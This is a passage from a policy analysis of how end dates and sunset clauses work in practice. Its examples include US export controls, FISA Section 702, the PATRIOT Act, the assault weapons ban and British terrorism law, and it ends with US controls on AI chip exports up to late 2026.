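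The expiry date of Congress's law may therefore matter more to a president who wants to end a restriction than to one who wants to keep it. Suppose Congress lets a sanctions law lapse on half of its expiry dates, and the president independently wants to keep the sanctions half the time. If the law is the only legal basis for the sanctions, they end on half of those dates. If the president can also use IEEPA, they end on only a quarter of them, because Congress must let the law lapse and the president must also choose not to continue the sanctions.

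Congress is more likely to let a law expire when it knows that the president will keep the restriction, as happened repeatedly with export controls. A law's expiry can therefore be a very poor guide to whether people can trade freely. During all five long lapses of the Export Administration Act, there was in practice almost no chance that the controls would end with the law.

An affected company should therefore consider what the president wants, which other powers are available, and whether those powers cover the same restrictions. Since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, for example, a president can't use IEEPA as a substitute for every trade law. That ruling is unlikely to help a buyer of controlled technology, because IEEPA's text expressly covers exports.

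Congress can close off the substitute by limiting IEEPA. In 1988 it barred presidents from using the law to restrict trade in publications, films and other informational materials, and in 1994 it strengthened the exemption. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, largely because the restrictions probably exceeded these limits. The government could not get around the limits by declaring another emergency, and it took a new act of Congress, in April 2024, to require TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

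## Expiry dates in domestic legislation

Israel's record suggests that legislatures renew temporary domestic laws less routinely than is commonly assumed. According to Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, most of the temporary laws he studied in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had expired. Such laws had also become more common, rising from 3.5% of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.4% in the nineteenth, elected in 2013.

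A count of expired laws doesn't show that contested restrictions usually end, because many temporary laws deal with a single budget year or emergency and nobody wants them afterwards. An Israeli law of 2003, which stopped most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residency or citizenship by marrying an Israeli, also began with a one-year term, but the Knesset kept renewing it until July 2021, when the vote tied at 59 to 59 and the law expired. The interior ministry continued to hold up applications, and the Knesset passed a new version in March 2022. The count could include this law, although most couples gained little from the gap.

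### The PATRIOT Act

Surveillance laws are a good test of the claim about routine renewal because powerful agencies defend them and warn of terrorist attacks if they expire. These laws give the government powers instead of directly forbidding anything, so they aren't restrictive measures in the strict sense, but their end dates work the same way.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen describes the debate over renewal as particularly intense. But in March 2006, after short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent.

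Congress gave the other two provisions new end dates. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which can follow a suspect from one phone to another. Section 215 let investigators seek "any tangible thing", such as business records, and lowered the standard they had to meet, as Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. Congress sometimes moved the deadline by only a few months. One version of Liu's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Set to Expire* (2011) gave the date as 28 February 2011, and the next version, less than three weeks later, gave 27 May.

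Section 215 reached ten end dates. Congress extended it before eight of them, let it expire for about a day in June 2015 before reviving it, and let it expire again in March 2020.

The 2015 deadline had a more important effect than that brief gap, because it put pressure on Congress to reform Section 215. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Because Section 215 was about to expire, the programme's supporters could not preserve it simply by blocking reform. The USA FREEDOM Act revived Section 215 but ended the bulk collection.

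Section 215 expired in March 2020 because the two chambers had not agreed on the same bill, according to EFF, a digital rights group that had campaigned against the law. The House had already passed a renewal, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. The powers ended even though large majorities in both chambers had voted to renew them in some form.

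The powers did lapse, but not completely. Investigators could keep using them in investigations that had begun before the deadline. For new investigations, they still had grand jury subpoenas and an older version of Section 215, which covered hotels and car rental companies but not, for example, bookshops.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is much more important to the intelligence agencies. It lets them make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

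Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an end date. Each renewal has set a new one, and Congress has generally used the renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| End date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended it to 19 January 2018 |
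| 19 January 2018 | Renewed it to the end of 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it for two years, just after the deadline |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it to 30 April |
| 30 April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Did not extend it |

Given this record, it was reasonable in early 2026 to expect another renewal, but the terms had become shorter as the dispute over warrants grew. The two-year term granted in 2024 was the shortest of any full renewal, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* points out.

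In April 2026 Republican defections defeated a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal. Congress then passed two short extensions, the second by 261 votes to 111 in the House, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The bill for the second, printed in the Congressional Record, only replaced one date with another.

By early June, Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. Then Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll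 Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law expired the next day.

The NSA continued to collect foreigners' emails after Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. A special court had reportedly approved the programme for a year in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

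The more important date is therefore 17 March 2027, when the court's approval is expected to run out. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) explains that privacy groups want Congress to wait because they expect to have more leverage afterwards. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was unclear in mid-November whether Congress would restore the law through the annual defence act, and the law was still out of force in early December.

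If Congress doesn't act by March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a huge change for a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Presidents kept export controls going with similar orders, but an order on surveillance would probably face stronger legal challenges.

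It's too early to say that Section 702 has lapsed. Its temporary forerunner, the Protect America Act, expired in February 2008, but existing orders remained in force until Congress passed Section 702 that July. Existing orders could again remain in force until Congress acts. Still, the country's most heavily defended surveillance law missed its deadline, which would not have happened if renewal were routine.

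### The assault weapons ban

The federal assault weapons ban ended more cleanly. The 1994 law banned making and selling many semiautomatic guns with military-style features, as well as new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep or sell existing ones. The House passed the ban in a separate vote by only 216 to 214, and supporters accepted the ten-year limit as part of the compromise.

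The law also required the attorney general to study its effects, so Congress had some evidence when the end date approached. In 2004 a team led by the criminologist Christopher Koper and funded by the Justice Department found no clear reduction in gun violence, but cautioned that it was too early for a final judgement, partly because so many older magazines were still in circulation. Both sides could cite the study, gun owners to argue that the ban had failed and gun control groups to argue that it needed more time.

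The evidence probably had little effect on whether Congress renewed the federal assault weapons ban. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Supporters of that bill then voted against the amended version. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban expired on 13 September.

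Gun makers could then sell rifles and magazines that the ban had covered, and they sold millions. Buyers in California and a few other states gained much less because those states had their own bans. Congress has not enacted a federal replacement, although the House narrowly passed a bill for one in 2022.

A permanent ban would very probably have survived 2004, because opponents could hardly have repealed a measure that 52 senators had just voted to extend. This is one of the clearest examples of an end date changing the outcome.

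### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in Britain. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers were to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

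Parliament renewed or replaced the law for 26 years. It passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each with "temporary" in the title. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government in 1983, recommended dropping the word. The 1984 Act could last at most five years. Parliament replaced it with the 1989 Act, which had no such limit, and then made most of the powers permanent in the Terrorism Act 2000.

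Renewal was much easier than in the United States. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, and each year members debated ministerial orders that they could accept or reject but not amend. Labour voted against renewal for much of its time in opposition, without changing the result.

The yearly votes did help to end one of the powers, exclusion orders, which lapsed in 1998 when the Labour government left them out of the renewal. A later law doubled the maximum detention before charge in terrorism cases from 14 to 28 days in 2006. The longer limit also needed regular renewal, and in January 2011 a new government let it lapse, returning the maximum to 14 days.

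The fallback probably made that decision easier, since it is easier to let a power expire when something tolerable remains in force. In 2011 the police could still hold terrorism suspects for two weeks, whereas ministers who let the 1974 powers expire would have had to explain why the police no longer had special powers against the IRA.

### How Texas reviews its agencies

American states have applied end dates to whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general law of this kind in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. The best-known law still in force is the one Texas adopted in 1977.

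The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews most state agencies every 12 years. Its staff study whether the state still needs each agency and how well it works. The commission then holds public hearings and makes recommendations, and the legislature must pass a bill for the agency to continue. If it doesn't, the agency normally has a year to wind up its business.

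Since 1979, the legislature has considered about twenty agencies in a typical regular session, or around 500 reviews in all. It has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and about 50 more after transferring their work to other bodies. So about 8% of reviews ended an agency outright, about 10% merged it or moved its work, and the remaining four fifths kept it. With a 12-year term and an 8% chance of abolition at each review, an agency would last 150 years on average by the formula T/p.

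These figures are rough, and they understate the effect of the reviews, because the legislature usually changes an agency's powers or management when renewing it, and even a merger can save money. But when Texas moves a licensing board's work to another department, people in that trade still need a licence, so the move counts as a replacement in the terms used for trade restrictions.

The need to pass a renewal bill also gives legislators something to bargain with. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas Senate, used the approaching end dates of the state medical board and four other agencies to force a special session. Patrick wanted a law restricting which public toilets transgender people could use. The session renewed the agencies but did not pass that law. Hungary similarly used the renewals of the EU's sanctions on Russia to bargain.

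In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the state board of plumbing examiners, which licenses plumbers. The governor, Greg Abbott, kept the board running until 2021 with emergency powers still available because of Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The legislature then renewed the board. Plumbers had reason to doubt that their licences would disappear, much as American exporters could doubt that export controls would lapse.

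End dates can affect many more rules when they cover a state's regulations directly. Idaho's regulations expire every year unless the legislature renews them, and in 2019 the legislature adjourned without doing so, leaving more than 8,000 pages of rules about to expire. Governor Brad Little reissued most of them as temporary rules but used the opportunity to drop some and simplify others. By the end of the year, the state said it had cut or simplified about three quarters of its rules, far more than a routine renewal would have changed.

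Jones and Quandt's 2025 study examines the effect of sunset laws on state economies from 1963 to 2022. It reports economic gains but doesn't measure how many agencies or rules ended. The gains could come from terminations, from better rules after a review, or from other policies that the same states adopted. The laws' effect is also hard to isolate because most states adopted them within about five years, when oil prices and recessions were affecting those states very differently. Quandt works for an institute that promotes sunset laws, which is a reason for other researchers to check the result, but not a reason to dismiss it.

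### Learning from experience or winning votes

There are two main theories of why legislators pass temporary laws. In the first, which Gersen develops at length, an end date helps them learn. They can act on a new risk while they know little about it, then reconsider when they have better information. Gersen traces part of this argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution because it would force Congress to debate regularly whether to keep an army.

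The second theory is that an end date helps a bill pass. Legislators who would otherwise reject the law accept it because they expect another chance to stop it. By the time that chance comes, the law has supporters who depend on it, and the legislature renews it. Gersen accepts that politics plays a part, and warns that temporary laws could make bad policy last if they are easier to pass or get less scrutiny at renewal.

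The strongest statistical evidence for the voting theory comes from *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015), a study of bills in the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). Sponsors may add end dates because their bills are in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without end dates would mislead. Fagan and Bilgel therefore needed something that affects the choice of an end date but has no other effect on the bill's chances, and they used the number of children a legislator had.

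The estimated effect of an end date on a bill's chance of becoming law is 60% on average, but about 20% for the bills that had one.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but there is some reason to doubt the numbers. If the 60% means percentage points, it is far too large to apply to bills in general, since only about 4% of the bills introduced in that Congress became law. The method also fails if family size is related to anything else that helps a legislator pass bills, such as age, which tends to bring seniority. It is also strange that end dates appear to help least in the bills that have them, because a sponsor looking for votes would use them where they help most.

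Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested the idea in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It had no end date, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of its results. Participants then said how much they supported it.

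An end date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this one-sided compromise a "sucker" effect.

Each of the 18 versions of the law had only about 90 readers, so the difference between liberals and conservatives needs replication. Underhill and Ayres also point out that they ran the survey in late 2019, when Republicans controlled the White House and the Senate. (Democrats controlled the House.) The result is stronger evidence against a large general effect on public opinion than against Fagan and Bilgel's finding, because a sponsor in Congress may need to persuade only a few wavering members. The assault weapons ban, for example, passed the House by two votes.

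Evidence that legislators later renew laws with expiry dates is mixed. Congress made 14 PATRIOT Act provisions permanent and Britain renewed its terrorism law, but Congress let the assault weapons ban expire. According to Underhill and Ayres, putting end dates on some of the 2017 US tax cuts lowered the law's projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and critics predicted that Congress would extend those cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of the expiring individual cuts permanent. Voters rarely reward legislators for letting a tax cut expire, so tax cuts are easier to renew than restrictions that hurt somebody.

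The learning theory has less support as an explanation of why laws end. Bar-Siman-Tov found that most temporary laws in Israel expired, but his findings also cast doubt on the idea that legislators use such laws to experiment and improve regulation. Congress had studies of the assault weapons ban but did not seriously debate them. Section 215 ended after a president's complaint about the FBI, and Section 702 was not renewed by its deadline because of an appointment.

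The theory better explains how laws change when Congress renews them. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's own procedures for approving searches of Americans' messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the number of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had tightened its procedures before the renewal, so the law can't explain the whole drop, but an agency that needs Congress's vote every few years has a good reason to correct its practices before each vote.

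## Controls on computers and AI chips, 1995 to 2026

If end dates help governments learn, they should be most useful for computers, because hardware improves so fast that a sensible limit can cover ordinary office machines a few years later. But the United States has mostly controlled computers without end dates. It still loosened its limits repeatedly around 2000, while its controls on AI chips have mostly tightened since they began in 2022.

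### The four computer tiers

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced that it would sort countries into four "computer tiers", and the rules took effect the following January. They measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

| Tier | Countries | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of western Europe | No licence needed |
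| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and most of Latin America | Licence needed above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India and Russia | Licence needed above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost all sales blocked |

The tiers had no end date. They relied on sellers to judge whether a Tier 3 customer was military, and that check failed within a year. In late 1996 Silicon Graphics, a US computer maker, sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a licence.

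Congress responded in the annual defence act of November 1997. Companies had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and Commerce had to check on the machine after delivery. To raise that limit, a president had to send Congress a report justifying the change and then wait 180 days. Moving a country out of Tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

The effect was close to the opposite of a sunset clause, because if nobody acted, the limit stayed the same and covered more ordinary computers every year. Even when the president set a new limit, it was out of date before it took effect, because if computers double in speed every 18 months, they get about 26% faster during a 180-day wait. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users, was fast enough to fall under the export limits, and Apple boasted about this in its advertising.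 Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

By then presidents were raising the limits every few months. The table shows the levels above which a sale to a Tier 3 country needed a licence.

| Announced | Civilian users (MTOPS) | Military users (MTOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
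| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. An Indian university that wanted an 8,000-MTOPS computer needed a licence in 1996 but not after the 1999 increase, so the restriction on that machine ended in less than four years, although no one had set an end date. The fastest computers of the day had also improved, however, so the university was no closer to buying one.

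Poland, Brazil and some other countries moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 in 1999. In January 2001, ten days before he left office, President Clinton moved up all the remaining Tier 2 countries. The middle tier had no expiry date, but it was eliminated within about five years.

Presidents of both parties raised the limits mainly because they thought the old ones could no longer be enforced. Many companies sold machines that would have counted as supercomputers a few years earlier, and buyers could get similar performance by wiring ordinary computers together. Computer makers also lobbied hard for higher limits. None of this showed that the computers had become harmless. In March 2001 GAO, Congress's audit agency, said that the president's report had not adequately justified the latest increase, but the increase went ahead. The reports gave Congress a chance to object without requiring it to vote,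 so they were a much weaker check than a sunset clause that requires renewal.

### The tiers that nobody removed

The computer tiers are still in US export law thirty years later. In April 2006, Commerce issued a rule that replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop as the unit of computer performance and moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1, according to the Federal Register (2006). Most of the rule took effect immediately, but Bulgaria's move took effect on 3 June, probably because Congress required 120 days' notice. The rule also deleted a section of special requirements for high-performance computers.

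It did not delete all of them. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked for updates in August 2026, still requires anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country to include a "security safeguard plan". *License Exception APP (Section 740.7 of the EAR)*, a web page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, lists only two of the original tiers. Tier 2 was removed in 2001, and the regulations now name each country still under embargo.

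The performance limits also kept rising. The 2006 rule replaced the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with one of 0.75 weighted teraflops. In a more recent text of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, one of the limits is 140 weighted teraflops, which applies to some of the know-how that companies may share with people from Tier 3 countries.

The old tiers probably matter little to most buyers now, because the most sensitive chips have their own, much stricter rules. An end date might have prompted somebody to ask whether to keep the tiers, but it would have changed little for exporters, because Commerce had already raised the limits far above what most of their customers wanted to buy.

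### An encryption limit that expired

The clearest case of a technology control ending because of its expiry date comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to control mass-market encryption products, such as software sold in shops, if they used keys longer than 64 bits. Their lists had largely exempted such software until then. The control would expire after two years unless every member agreed to renew it.

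Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key, which was already common in web browsers, takes about 18 billion billion times as long to guess as a 64-bit one. The limit mattered a great deal to companies that wanted to sell secure software abroad and to intelligence agencies that wanted to read foreign messages.

The members did not renew the limit, and it lapsed in December 2000. Renewal required unanimity, but that can't be the whole explanation, since EU governments have renewed their economic sanctions on Russia 23 times under a similar rule. By 2000 most of the important members had changed their minds. France had loosened its strict domestic rules on encryption in early 1999, Germany had endorsed strong encryption that summer, and the United States had opened up exports of retail encryption products in January 2000. The unanimity rule would have mattered more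 if the United States, the limit's main sponsor, had not largely given up the policy.

After the key-length limit on mass-market products expired, software companies still had to check their own country's rules to find out whether they could export, because Wassenaar decisions don't bind anybody directly and each member writes its own export rules. The United States kept its corresponding 64-bit limit until June 2002, and even then companies had to submit stronger products for a technical review before exporting them. Controls on other kinds of encryption stayed on the Wassenaar lists.

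### The one-year class for new technology

The US government has its own temporary class of controls, 0Y521, for technology so new that it isn't on the ordinary control list. Commerce created the class in 2012. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. If the Defense and State departments agree, Commerce can add an item that would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or one that there are foreign policy reasons to control.

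An item can stay in the class for one year, according to eCFR's *Regional stability*. Commerce is supposed to move it to a permanent place on the control list within that time. If it doesn't, the item drops into a residual category called EAR99, whose items most buyers can receive without a licence. Commerce can extend the one-year period twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group. After three years, Commerce can extend it further only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy.

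This design is good in that it lets the government act quickly on a new technology and ends the control by default. But the government can meet every condition for an extension by itself. It only has to have submitted a proposal to other countries, and they don't have to accept it. There is also no limit on the number of extensions after the third year.

On 6 January 2020 Commerce added an early US control on AI software to the class. It covered software specially designed to train neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. The control applied only if the software had several features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. Exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada.

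Commerce used both ordinary one-year extensions, in January 2021 and January 2022. From January 2023, only the Under Secretary's finding could keep the software in the class. The control, which had a one-year term, therefore lasted at least three years. This is only one item, and probably a difficult one, because other governments had to be persuaded to control a kind of software that was changing quickly.

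If a temporary control is not extended, a permanent one is often the most likely outcome, because the class exists to give officials time to write one. An exporter who saw that an item had left the class would still have to check whether the control had lapsed, leaving the item in EAR99, or had been replaced by a control on the main list, usually with no end date.

### End dates on permission to export

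The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed versions for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay just within the rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so those versions needed a licence too. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries.

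The main limit on processing speed in the 2020s did not rise as chips improved, unlike the limits of the 1990s. Officials in the 1990s largely accepted that other countries would get better computers and tried to keep the limit above what was widely available. By the 2020s, officials wanted China to fall further behind, and only a handful of companies could make the chips, so faster hardware gave officials little reason to loosen the rules.

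One provision of the 2023 chip rule had an end date, but its expiry would make the controls tighter. The provision, in effect from 17 November 2023 to 1 January 2026, contained a temporary general licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The licence let certain companies from the United States and friendly countries keep sending less sensitive items to factories in China and some other places while they looked for suppliers elsewhere.

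Under a rule from January 2025, Commerce presumes that many chips made with advanced manufacturing processes are AI chips that need a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Another temporary permission gave designers based in a number of friendly countries an easier way to avoid that presumption until 13 April 2026, after which they would have had to apply for approval. Four days before the deadline, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) postponed it.

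Commerce had good reasons for both dates, since companies needed time to adjust and the government did not want to exempt them forever. But because the dates apply to exemptions, they reverse the usual effect of a sunset clause. If the government does nothing, companies lose their exemption, so they have to lobby for an extension, while people who want tighter controls only have to wait. An expiry date in the chip rules may therefore mark the end of an exemption rather than the end of a restriction.

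### The rise and fall of the AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest thing to the old computer tiers came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in the world and then made exceptions that sorted countries into three groups:

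| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Practically unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Malaysia | Limited by company and country, with more for approved data centres |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Practically none |

For a Tier 2 country, the basic allowance through 2027 was about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. A government that reached a security agreement with the United States could double this allowance. Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and companies that met strict security standards could build larger data centres outside the allowance.

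The allowances ran only to 2027, but the tiers were not set to end then. The paragraph of the regulations that imposed the worldwide licence requirement, as reproduced by eCFR, has no expiry date. A Tier 2 country that reached the end of its allowance would still have needed a licence for more chips.

The important date was the rule's planned start. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and public comments were due the same day, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The incoming Trump administration therefore had almost four months to decide what to do, while chip companies and several foreign governments protested. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

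The four-month delay worked partly like a sunset clause, because it forced a decision by a known date. But the rule would have taken effect if the administration had done nothing, so its opponents needed the administration to act. The change of government decided the outcome, because a president who supported the tiers could have kept them whatever dates the rule set.

### Eighteen months on the books

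The Commerce Department had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. In June 2026 the official online copy still required a licence for advanced chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Exporters to Poland had to rely on the government's promise not to enforce the rule.

In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the announcement of May 2025 had not waived the licence requirement for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were to be delivered elsewhere. This requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients that exporters should keep applying for licences in such cases. Exporters therefore still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, but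 not a Malaysian company's.

Meanwhile, in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China. In July, Commerce also eased controls for the United Arab Emirates. Both changes were new government decisions, and neither depended on an old restriction expiring.

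### What replaced it in November 2026

Commerce formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after promising not to enforce it. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and a control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that Commerce kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with US technology.

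The document that removed the old tiers also created new restrictions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Commerce considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. The requirement doesn't apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company in Johor can get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor there.

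The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by Wiley, another law firm. A Chinese company that could not buy chips could therefore use them in somebody else's data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, which is small for a modern AI data centre. The systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

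The AI Diffusion Rule ended for some countries and was replaced for others. Poland was in the restricted middle tier and is not on the new list, so the restriction ended for Polish buyers. Malaysian buyers were in the same tier but had never needed a licence, because the United States had not enforced the rule. When Commerce formally repealed it, it also introduced the first restriction on them that it meant to enforce.

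In practice, the new arrangement also sorts countries into tiers of access to computing power, though the government doesn't call them that. Sales to most US allies need no licence. Sales to the five named countries need one unless the buyer is American, and the rules are strictest for sales to China. Commerce also restored older licence requirements for several dozen other countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia.

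### A comment deadline is not an end date

The rule's opening pages give several dates but no end date for the licence requirements. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

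Of these, the comment period is the easiest to mistake for a scheduled review, but the licence requirements don't expire if Commerce never replies to the comments. Commerce issued the measure as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce cited its authority under the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. Officials can revise the rule after reading the comments, and Malaysian companies have good reason to submit them.

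Earlier chip rules show that a comment deadline has little to do with how long a rule lasts. Comments on the October 2023 rule closed that December, and its licence requirements for countries other than China were among those that Commerce restored in November 2026. Comments on the AI Diffusion Rule closed on 15 May 2025. The government had said two days earlier that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it rescinded most of the rule a year and a half later.

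The opening summary describes how the restrictions could grow. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The summary describes no comparable steps by which Malaysia or Brazil could earn removal from the list. Commerce can remove a country whenever it likes, much as Clinton emptied the old Tier 2 in 2001, and a government that cracks down on smuggling may well persuade it to. But the decision would depend on the judgement of whoever runs Commerce at the time.

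## Whether an end date on compute tiers would be credible

The United States has never put an end date on the tiers that set countries' access to computers or AI chips, so the best evidence on how an end date would work comes from other measures. The table compares thirteen of them by the features most likely to affect whether an end date is kept.

| Measure | Who must renew it | Vote or finding needed | Who gains from renewal | Other legal authority | Who can enforce the end date | Outcome |
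|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US antidumping duties | Commerce and the USITC | A finding from each | US producers | A new antidumping case | WTO and US courts, in part | 42% of decided reviews ended the order up to 2008; very few defended orders have ended since 2023 |
| EU steel safeguard | Nobody can | None possible | EU steelmakers | Ordinary trade law | WTO | Replaced by tighter limits |
| US 150-day surcharge | Congress | Act of Congress | Protected firms, the Treasury | Section 301 | US courts | Replaced at once |
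| Textile quotas | Nobody could | None possible | Textile makers in rich countries | Special safeguard against China | WTO | Lapsed for most countries; replaced for China until 2008 |
| Price rule for Chinese goods | Nobody could | None possible | Industries competing with China | A disputed reading of the GATT; new EU law | WTO | US kept its method; EU replaced its own |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia | EU governments | Unanimity | Governments pressing Russia | Emergency economic powers, for some assets | EU courts | Renewed 23 times out of 23 |
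| UN sanctions on Mali | Security Council | Nine votes, no veto | Backers of the peace agreement | None at the UN | Nobody | Lapsed at the UN |
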